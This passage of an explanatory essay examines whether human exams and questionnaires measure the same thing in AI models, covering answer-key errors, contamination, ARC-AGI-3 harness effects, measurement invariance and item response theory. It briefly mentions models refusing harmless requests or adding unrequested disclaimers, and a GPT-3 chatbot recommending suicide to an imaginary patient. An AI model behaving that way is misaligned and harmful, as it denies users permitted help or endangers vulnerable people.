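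If a model with perfect knowledge lost a mark for each of those errors, it would score about 93.5%, while a model that had memorised the key would score 100%. Errors can therefore reverse a ranking. In an invented example, model X has memorised nothing and knows 95% of the answers, while model Y has memorised the key for half the questions and knows 85% of the rest. With a perfect key, X scores 95% and Y scores 92.5%. If 6.5% of the keys are wrong, X scores 0.95 × 0.935, or 88.8%, and Y scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.935, or 89.7%. A model that often gives the keyed answer to questions with known errors has very likely seen the key.

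Humanity's Last Exam was especially exposed to this problem because it filtered out questions that models answered correctly. A question with a wrong key easily passes such a filter, since a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If just 4% of the roughly 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would have made up more than a fifth of the 13,000 questions left after the filter, and the expert reviewers would have had to catch them.

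Some faulty questions remained in the exam. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, used a search program and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. It reported that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. In a later review by the exam's organisers, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. Even at the lower rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82% in those subjects.

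Models can help find such errors. Nananukul and Kejriwal listed the 107 medical questions, 3.5% of the total, that all twelve of their models missed, and looked more closely at those where at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Such agreement can mean that the answer key is wrong, but the models may also have learned the same error from similar training text.

### Exams written after training ended

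The best evidence against memorisation is a high score on questions that did not exist when the model was trained. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported solving five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, for 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Contestants have to write full proofs, so there are no options to choose from or letter key to memorise. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs by the standards they used for students. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's, which is weaker evidence because the company arranged the marking itself.

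Six problems are a small sample, and a proof exam is unlike most exam benchmarks. The law school admission test, which Ku studied, is more typical. Ku compares the April 2025 test, which came after every model's stated training cutoff, with ten older tests that could have been in the training data.

| Model | Ten older tests (1,037 questions) | April 2025 test (77 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% |
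| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 100% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 53.2% |

None of the six stronger models lost more than 2.5 points, or about two questions, on the new test. Their scores should have fallen more if they had relied on remembered questions. The small model in the last row lost ten points, a drop that chance could only just explain on a test of 77 questions. Ku also switched off written reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two models that allowed it. Remembered answers would not need that reasoning, but accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mainly on the logic questions.

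These results make it very hard to explain the top scores as recall of particular questions, but they do not rule out practice on the same type of test. The law school admission test keeps the same format, and its owners publish an old test every year, so a model can train on hundreds of similar questions before it is tested on new ones. Applicants prepare in the same way, though none of them can work through everything ever published about the test.

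## Are people and machines too different to share a scale?

People and machines are too different for any single number to rank them reliably. Even if a test has no other flaws, such as questions the model has already seen or errors in the answer key, a model's score could still mean something different from a person's. This does not rule out comparing people and machines on one ability at a time, or comparing a model with its successor.

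The reason lies in *ability profiles*, the patterns of strengths and weaknesses that test-takers have across abilities. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Exam writers leave out what practically every person knows.
2. From the rest, they choose questions that separate people from one another.
3. Machines find different things hard.
4. So a machine's score does not support the conclusions that a person's score supports.
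5. So no single scale ranks people and machines reliably.

The first three steps are factual claims. The other two are inferences, and they could fail even if all three claims are true.

### What any fool knows

Exam writers have good reason to leave out easy questions, because a question that nearly everyone gets right has almost no effect on how candidates rank. If a share *p* of candidates answer a question correctly, the variance of its marks (a measure of their spread) is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half the candidates are right and less than 0.01 when 99% are.

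In 2014 Davis argued that exams are poor tests of machines because they skip the science that "any fool knows". He imagined a program that could manipulate the equations of general relativity but lacked any knowledge of how things work in the ordinary world. In one of his examples, someone packing a picnic has a watermelon eight inches thick and a sandwich bag four inches wide. The watermelon won't fit, and folding it won't help, but a slice might go in. His other questions include whether you can see your hand when it is inside a pocket, and what the child of an eagle and an alligator would be.

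A person and a program with the same exam score could know very different amounts of a subject. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the subject is obvious to every adult and the exam covers only the other 40%. Both score 80%. The person knows 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 92%, of the subject. If the program knows only half of the obvious part, it knows 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 62%.

How much everyday knowledge a program needs to pass an exam depends on the exam. Davis went through 75 questions from a practice test for the SAT in physics and found that only eight drew on knowledge of the real world, most of them slightly. The one rich example was about an airline passenger who hangs a ring from a chain and has to work out whether the plane could be speeding up. The fourth-grade Regents test is weaker support for his argument that exams leave out everyday knowledge, because nearly all its questions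 involve the real world. Davis conceded that its biology questions left a much smaller gap.

### Four consequences for testing

After the release of GPT-3, Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew four consequences for anyone who gives human tests to AI systems:

- People and AI systems differ in what they find difficult. A program might be able to say what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, an eighth-grade exam question, but not whether it is possible to fold a watermelon.
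- AI systems can be sensitive to changes that a person would not notice. A stray space at the end of a line made GPT-3 fail a question that it would otherwise have got right.
- Testers cannot assume that a machine has the abilities they assume in people, such as common sense or knowing when to answer "I don't know". No exam rewards that answer.
- AI systems make grotesque errors, and if these are rare, a controlled test may miss them.

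Even a very good test would struggle to detect rare, grotesque errors. If a system answers *n* questions without making one, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Making none on a 200-question exam is compatible with a rate of 1.5%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 questions. The same arithmetic applies to people, but examiners have a lifetime's experience of what people do, so they already know that a competent medical student won't recommend suicide to a patient, as a chatbot running on GPT-3 did to an imaginary one.

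Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind AI Snake Oil, reached a similar conclusion in 2023, but they were more concerned with how a model gets its answers. They argued that a model has seen so many similar questions that it can manage with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. Bar exam questions also resemble each other more than they resemble the problems lawyers face at work, and professional exams overemphasize subject knowledge, where language models are strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor credited the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for people lack construct validity when applied to bots.

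Riemer and Peter (2026) make the same case about newer models in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. They say that a student's bar exam score helps predict that the student will be a competent lawyer, while a model's score shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers.

Part of this objection has weakened, because Ku found high scores on a new law school admission test, and recall of particular questions can hardly explain them. But a new test in a familiar format is much narrower than a lawyer's work, so the objection about professional practice still holds.

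### Do models fail where people fail?

If entirely different things were hard for machines than for people, machines' errors would be unrelated to how difficult people find a question. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named large cities near a given place, answered science questions, and edited or reformatted text, with each kind of task worded in 15 ways.

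The team gave every item a difficulty from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage of people who would fail it. They calibrated this scale with a survey of people's expectations. The three-letter anagram "efe" was rated 18, and a 16-letter anagram was rated 97.

Models made more errors on the items that people considered harder, and the correlation was high in almost every case. The claim that different things are hard for machines and people is therefore too strong as a general rule. However, there was almost no level of difficulty low enough for the models to be reliably correct. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. Overall, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest items, and Zhou's team describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more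 but fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

Examiners can infer from a pass on a hard exam that a candidate knows the basics only if candidates who can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones. That assumption failed for these models, even though they too did worse on hard questions. The study does not cover models that use tools or write out long reasoning, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

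The pattern also depends on the kind of task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on one set of abstract visual puzzles, reports no correlation between how difficult the puzzles were for people and how difficult they were for AI systems. A likely reason is that many text questions are hard for both because they concern rare facts, while puzzles about shapes and objects don't depend on such facts. Few people have heard of an obscure town, for example, and few documents in a model's training data mention it.

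### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests around such puzzles. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of simple turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player has to work these out by trying things, using only basic ideas like the fact that objects persist and can collide.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful human tester took *h* actions to finish a level and the model took *a*, the model gets (*h*/*a*)² of the credit for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total.

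In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would get that score if it finished only the first level of every five-level game and took three to four times as many moves as a person.

The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games because it included only games that at least two of ten testers finished. A typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The gap in March between AI and an ordinary person was therefore very wide, but smaller than the gap between 0.5% and 100%.

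The selection of games also widened the gap between human and AI scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the competition, describes every version of the test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test designed this way can show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

The gap closed within half a year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods for handling long conversations. With the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions, and acknowledged that they had not.

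Some of the gain may have come from practice, since developers had several months to train models on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colours. ARC Prize does not say that Astra's developers trained it this way. It cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

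### Davis's examples today

Current models almost certainly answer the watermelon questions correctly. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 was already close to perfect on easy science questions, including everyday ones such as what happens when you shine a light through a diamond. Davis's own questions are no longer much of a test, because they have been public since 2014 and models may have trained on them.

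Some of the machine weaknesses that Davis listed in his OECD chapter also look dated. He pointed out that a champion Go program could not play on a board one line wider than standard, whereas a human beginner might not notice the difference. Astra, however, worked out dozens of unfamiliar games without instructions. Davis also thought machines were far behind people at handling objects. Anthropic now says that robots controlled by Claude Fable 5.2 have solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, although a company's demonstration is weaker evidence than an independent test.

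There is less evidence that models have become better at saying "I don't know". Earlier models often gave no usable answer when they failed, while GPT-4 almost always answered, rightly or wrongly. Zhou's data stop at GPT-4, so they cannot show whether later models are better at recognising what they do not know.

In 2014 Davis was thinking of a program built for one exam that might well know nothing else, whereas a language model picks up a good deal of everyday knowledge from its training text. If the program in the invented example knew 98% of the obvious part of the subject instead of half, it would know about 91% of the whole, almost as much as the person. Telling these two programs apart requires a separate test of the obvious part, because an exam can't distinguish them.

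Models still have uneven abilities. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to thezvi's November 2026 newsletter post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A *jagged profile* has very high and very low points where a person's would be more even. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the unevenness to training, arguing that models reason well in fields where they have enough knowledge and where software can check their answers exactly. If that is right, the low points will move as developers turn to new fields, and a list of things machines cannot do will soon be out of date.

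### From different profiles to no scale at all

When a machine is much better at some abilities than others, its overall rank against people depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose a person scores 60 on two abilities, and a machine scores 95 on the first and 30 on the second. If the second ability has weight *w* and the first has weight 1 − *w*, the machine's overall score is 95 − 65*w*, while the person's is always 60. The machine ranks higher only if *w* is below about 0.54. The right weight depends on what someone wants the ranking for, so more accurate testing would not settle which should rank higher.

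Two separate scales avoid this problem, because the machine is 35 points ahead on one ability and 30 behind on the other whatever the weights. The critics accept something close to this, since Narayanan and Kapoor object to collapsing many dimensions into one number, and Davis advises testers to look for strengths and weaknesses instead of giving a score from 0 to 100. Separate scales require *measurement invariance*, meaning that each test relates to its ability in the same way in people and machines. Different profiles are a reason to check for invariance but do not prove that it is missing.

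The argument is even weaker against comparing one model with the next. If the machine's successor scores 97 and 45, it is better however the two scores are weighted. Two language models also probably share more weaknesses with each other than with a person, so whatever an exam leaves out should distort the comparison less. The comparison can still mislead, though. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were mostly on harder questions, so its higher total score did not mean it had become more dependable on easy ones.

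Even on a single ability, how people and machines compare depends on what is counted. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, and Astra used fewer of them than people did. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they solved, so Astra cost about twenty times as much per game.

### Unequal test conditions

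Some of the apparent difference between human and machine abilities may come from unequal test conditions, as the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone has argued. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A low score may reflect an obstacle in the test that has little to do with the ability being tested, and people and machines often face different obstacles.

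In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model kept only a record of recent moves and its own brief notes. A human player remembers why she made her last move, but the model had to work out the game again each turn.

OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, which cut its deficit to the average tester from about 35 points to about 10, based on OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and the foundation considers the public games too easy to be a valid measure of progress. But the foundation's own runs of Astra on the non-public games showed a similar effect. Astra scored 96.7%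 in OpenAI's preferred set-up even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than at full effort with the standard harness.

Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between models. After Astra's release, many reports contrasted its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology site TNW, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses and admits that TNW had printed the comparison too. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

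A harness built by a team at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The foundation takes this as evidence that researchers can build their own understanding of particular games into a harness. It keeps the standard version so that every developer's model faces the same conditions, and because it thinks a truly general intelligence should not need special help. This rule is sensible for ranking models, but it does not make the conditions equal for people and machines.

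People have disadvantages too. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and the model wrote software for each game, including a route-finder for a maze and a program to predict the movements of patrolling guards. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so the human baseline may understate what people could do with similar help.

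## How can we test whether an exam measures the same thing in both?

Psychologists check whether a test measures the same thing in two groups by comparing the groups' answers to each question, as well as their total scores. If an exam works the same way for people and models, the same questions should be hard for a person and a model of equal ability. Researchers who have compared people and models this way have usually found differences. Most used personality or attitude questionnaires, though, and there is less evidence from exams.

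### Calibrating a human test

Before designers use a psychological test or a major exam, they calibrate it. They try the questions on people and use the answers to work out what each question measures and how hard it is. Sühr and colleagues describe the process for a personality test, and exam designers follow much the same steps:

1. The designers decide what they want to measure and in whom. A personality test might cover five traits in English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.
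2. They write questions whose answers should depend on those traits.
3. They give the questions to a sample of the people the test is for.
4. They analyse the answers. For an exam question, they look at how many people got it right and whether those people also did well on the rest of the test. If they did not, the question probably measures something else.
5. They drop or rewrite weak questions and try again, ideally checking the final selection on answers that they did not use to make it.

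Designers first try out an exam, then score individuals and use the scores to predict how those people will behave or perform. Trials can involve hundreds or thousands of people, so Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, investigated whether language models could replace the human participants.

An exam's calibration holds for people like those in the sample. Sühr's team points out that nobody would use the SAT to assess young children, because its designers had older teenagers in mind. The designers of human exams did not have language models in mind either. A model's score might still mean the same thing as a person's, but someone would have to show that it does.

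### Measurement invariance

To say exactly what "measures the same thing" means, psychologists start with a simple model of how a test-taker's ability affects the mark for one question:

*X* = *a* + *λξ* + *e*

Here *X* is the mark, and *ξ* (xi) is the test-taker's true ability, which nobody can observe directly. The *loading* *λ* (lambda) is how much the average mark rises with each extra unit of ability. The *intercept* *a* is the average mark of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. Everything else that affects the mark, such as luck, is included in *e*.

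Meredith's definition of measurement invariance, from 1993, is

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

where *F* gives the probabilities of the possible marks and *g* is the test-taker's group. In words, once you know someone's ability, learning that they are a person or a model tells you nothing more about the marks to expect. The two groups can still have very different average marks, as long as the difference comes from ability.

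This is a demanding standard, so researchers usually test weaker forms of it, each of which includes the one before:

- **Same structure:** the same questions depend on the same abilities in both groups. If the algebra questions depend on one ability and the reading questions on another in people, they do so in models too.
- **Same loadings:** each question is also equally sensitive to ability in both groups.
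- **Same intercepts:** people and models of equal ability also get the same average mark on each question.

Average scores can be compared only if the intercepts are the same for people and models. Suppose ten questions have the same loadings in both groups, but each intercept is half a mark higher for models, perhaps because the style of question is familiar from their training data. A model will then score five marks more than a person of the same ability. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) therefore asks researchers to establish equal intercepts before comparing people's scores with models'. For answers on a scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", the equivalent requirement is equal thresholds, which are the points at which a respondent moves from one option to the next.

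### Item response theory and differential item functioning

Exam questions usually have right and wrong answers, and for these designers often use *item response theory*, a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. Brazil's national exam, the ENEM, which millions of students take each year, uses it, according to *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026). The simplest version is

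*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

where *P* is the chance of a correct answer, *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% if it is two units above, and it falls to 12% if ability is two units below. Fuller versions add the chance of guessing correctly and how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones.

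*Differential item functioning* occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. Graziotin et al. (2020), in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, give the example of testing programmers from continental Europe on code that uses imperial units. Good programmers may do badly because they don't know how many feet are in a mile. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) found eight questions on a well-known physics test that were much harder for one gender than for the other at equal ability. Two of them favoured women.

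Comparing total scores is a poor way to find such questions. Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues (2017) show in *Checking Equity* that two groups can have different totals even when no question is biased, since one group may simply know more. Two groups can also have equal totals when questions are biased, as in this invented example. Suppose an exam has two types of question. Type A has difficulty 2 for people and −1 for models, while type B has difficulty −2 for people and 1 for models. A person and a model both have ability 0. The table gives their chances of answering each type correctly and their expected number of correct answers on three 20-question tests.

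| | Chance on type A | Chance on type B | Ten A, ten B | Fifteen A, five B | Five A, fifteen B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 12% | 88% | 10 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| Model | 73% | 27% | 10 | 12.3 | 7.7 |

The model and the person tie on the balanced test, although every question on it is much harder for one of them than for the other. With fifteen questions of type A, the model gets about twice the person's score, and with fifteen of type B, the person wins easily. Their abilities don't change between tests, so who wins depends on the mix of questions.

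Researchers can estimate each question's difficulty separately in the two groups, put the estimates on a common scale and look for questions whose estimates differ. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses this method to check a new physics test for differences by race and gender.

Putting the estimates on a common scale is the difficult step, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. If the model's ability were 3 instead of 0 and every question were 3 units harder for it, its answers would look the same. Researchers therefore have to assume that some questions, or the questions on average, are equally hard for both groups. In the invented example, the model's ability is estimated at 3 if they assume type A questions are equally hard for both groups, −3 if they assume type B questions are, and 0 if they assume the two types are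 on average.

When both groups are students, this is seldom a serious problem, because most questions work much the same way for both. It is much harder to know which questions are equally hard for people and machines. The method also can't detect an advantage that helps models equally on every question, because it would count that advantage as ability.

### What questionnaires have shown

Sühr's team gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. In one item, respondents say how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The answer should depend on open-mindedness. In people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, which means open-mindedness explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. In GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6%. The team had to leave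 out 18 of the items because GPT-4 answered each one the same way all 100 times.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because 100 runs of GPT-4 are more like one person taking the questionnaire 100 times than like 100 people taking it once. One person's open-mindedness would hardly change between sittings, so it couldn't explain much of the variation in their answers, even if the questionnaire were a good measure of how people differ. However, Sühr and colleagues report that they also failed to find invariance in earlier experiments that created more variety, for example by telling the model to answer as different characters.

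A model can look human on a personality questionnaire without having a personality. Questionnaires reverse the scoring of about half their items, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to everything therefore gets 4 on about half the items and 2 on the rest, for an average of about 3. This is close to the averages in one human sample, which were between 2.89 and 3.66 for the five traits.

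Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, avoided the problem of repeated runs by comparing 50 different models. They gave each model 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, empathy and well-being. A single statistical dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores, while the next explained 12.0%. A model's position on the first dimension partly reflected how readily it claimed inner experiences and partly how far it gave socially desirable answers. Its score on an empathy questionnaire may therefore depend more on its willingness to claim feelings than on empathy.

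That explanation is incomplete. Human raters scored a sample of items for inner experience, social desirability and four other properties. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were related to the dimension. The researchers replaced the questionnaires' usual scoring with weights based on how the models' answers varied, which probably made a shared dimension easier to find. People didn't take the 45 questionnaires for the study, so it didn't directly test invariance.

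A questionnaire can reproduce some human patterns and still fail to predict what a model does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. As in people, higher sexism scores tended to go with higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers, and one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

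Jung's team then compared the scores with behaviour. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving house, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Their test scores had negative or weakly positive correlations with what they did, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative, ranging from weak to strong. A low sexism score did not guarantee unbiased letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt female candidates. With so few models, a correlation has to be nearly 0.5 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance could therefore explain the human-like pattern and the weaker negative correlations, but probably not a strong one.

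### When students and models answer the same exam questions

These results apply only partly to exams. Respondents to a questionnaire describe themselves, and a model's description of itself may have little to do with what it does. An exam samples the ability directly, so a model that solves a new physics problem has shown some ability in physics, regardless of how it describes itself. But exam questions can still be harder or easier for models than for people, and only exam data can show whether they are.

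Säuberli's team collected 549 questions in reading, history and economics from an American national school assessment and 504 from Cambridge reading exams for learners of English. They gave the questions to 18 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they compared the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer with the share of students who had answered correctly. The match was closest on the easiest level of the Cambridge exams, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. For fourth-grade history, some correlations were negative, so those models tended to assign the correct answer a higher probability on questions that fewer children got right. Larger models matched the students' results no better than smaller ones.

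The earlier study by Zhou and colleagues found a much closer link between what people find hard and where models fail. Its items ranged from trivial to nearly impossible, while the questions in one school exam are more similar in difficulty, which probably explains part of the difference. The models in Säuberli's study had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the results may not apply to the models of late 2026.

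Other exam studies also find weak links between how hard questions are for people and how models respond to them. On the Graduate Record Examination, people did significantly worse as questions became harder, but *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) found no clear drop for models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. It also cites evidence that small models sometimes match students better than large ones. If so, progress in AI could make models less like the people for whom examiners calibrated the tests.

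*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison. It used a 21-question physics test on relative motion that 267 first-year students at the University of Trento had taken. The questions had never been online, so the models could not have memorised them. Three models each answered every question 30 times.

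| | Students | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 62% | 73% | 89% | 97% |
| Drone seen from a boat | 84% | 0% | 40% | 93% |
| Pendulum in free fall | 31% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 did better than the students overall, so if the questions worked the same way for both, it should have done at least as well as they did on the drone question. It got that question wrong all 30 times. In the question, a drone crosses a river while a boat travels along the river, and the test-taker has to say whether the drone moves faster or slower as seen from the boat. GPT-5.2 misread the drawing, then applied the correct physics to its misreading. The pendulum question was far harder than the drone question for the students but far easier for GPT-5.2, much like types A and B in the invented example.

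Tufino and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode. With it on, the model's total rose to about 85% and it answered the pendulum question correctly every time, but it still scored close to zero on the drone question. Gemini 3 Flash did well on both questions, so a question's difficulty can also vary between models.

A single word can have the same effect. The English translation of another question used "comoving", a term with a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 got that version wrong 97% of the time, while 87% of the students got the Italian original right. When the team changed the word to "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time. The two Gemini models answered both versions correctly every time. Lin cites a more extreme case from a test of whether GPT-4 could follow what other people believe. The model's accuracy dropped from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box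 instead of in it.

A few such questions don't change the total score much. If GPT-5.2 had matched the students' 84% on the drone question, its score on the whole test would have risen by four points (84/21). The effect would be much larger on a test full of drawings.

Tufino's team also found that when the models were wrong, they tended to keep choosing the same wrong option, while the students' mistakes varied more. This difference is less informative, because 30 answers from one model would vary less than answers from 267 students even if the model reasoned as a student does.

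*Differential item functioning* analysis gives a more formal comparison. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applied it to a high-school chemistry test and a university entrance exam, using answers from human learners and six chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The analysis identified questions that were unusually easy or hard for the chatbots, and subject experts then looked for features that might explain why. The study included only six chatbots, though, and three were older versions of the other three.

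High scores will make such studies harder. If models get every question right, their answers can't show which questions are harder for them, so the exam may stop providing evidence about invariance. All three models in Tufino's study were right almost every time on 11 of the 21 questions.

### Should researchers stop giving human tests to AI?

In "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests", Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead. In their view, a model's score on a human intelligence or personality test is no evidence that it has the human trait until researchers have shown that the test works the same way for models.

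They also worry about misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. But they don't show that the lawyers relied on a bar exam score, so the case illustrates the danger of trusting AI too much more than the danger of exams.

The argument is strong against claims about traits, such as that a model has the intelligence of an average adult, but weaker against exams themselves. A model's score of 76% on bar exam questions still shows how many it answered correctly, even if the score doesn't measure legal reasoning as it would in a person. Sühr's team accepts that comparing models with people on human tests can teach researchers something about what models can do, and that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Their conclusion is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests.

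Their criticism also applies to comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a ten-point gain in law raises a model's average across all the questions nearly six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no reason to think that law is the better sign of general intelligence.

A test made for AI would also need calibrating, which raises several unsolved problems. One is whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population. If GPT-4 is an individual, running it 100 times shows how consistent it is, but not how models differ. If it is a population, researchers have to create its members, usually by telling it to play different characters, and the results may depend on which characters they choose. Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual. They did not use factor analysis, the usual way to estimate loadings,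 because they saw no agreed way to assemble a sample of models.

Defining a representative sample of models is itself a problem. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but developers had made many of them by modifying the same few originals. Closely related models add little new information. If, hypothetically, the 4,500 models belonged to 45 families of 100 and scores within a family had a correlation of 0.9, they would provide only as much information for estimating an average as about 50 independent models, by the standard formula 4,500/(1 + 99 × 0.9).

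It's also unclear whether the sample should represent every model ever released, the models people use today, or those that developers will release next year. Human populations change slowly enough for an exam's calibration to last for years, but a calibration based on 2024 models might be useless for 2026 models. Sühr's team suggests that the field may need methods that don't require a fixed population.

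Researchers can do some things with models that examiners can't do with students. They can change one word in a question and ask it again without the first version affecting the answer, and they can give several models the same extra training before a test.

Models' answers to one questionnaire designed for AI poorly matched how people rated their writing. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five stable factors, and the questionnaire was very reliable by the usual internal checks. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing for the same five qualities, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models'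 self-descriptions. Only wordiness showed a moderate match (0.40), and even that could have been chance. Models therefore describe themselves badly even in terms designed for them, so human concepts were not the only problem with the earlier questionnaires. A test of ability designed for AI could do better, because it wouldn't depend on what models say about themselves.

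## What does a high exam score predict?

A model's high exam score predicts high scores on other tests fairly well, and good results in professional work much less well. The score could predict either even if the exam measures something different in models than in people. But the evidence has to come from models, because a test calibrated on people can lose its predictive value when models take it, as Sühr and colleagues warn.

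### Looking for a common factor

If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, a single number for each model can summarise most of the results. That number is the model's score on a *common factor*, a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a common factor for people in 1904, after noticing that scores on quite different mental tests were correlated. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the same mathematics to AI, with benchmark tasks in place of test questions and models in place of test-takers.

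A common version of the calculation, principal component analysis, has four steps:

1. Make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are widely spread.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
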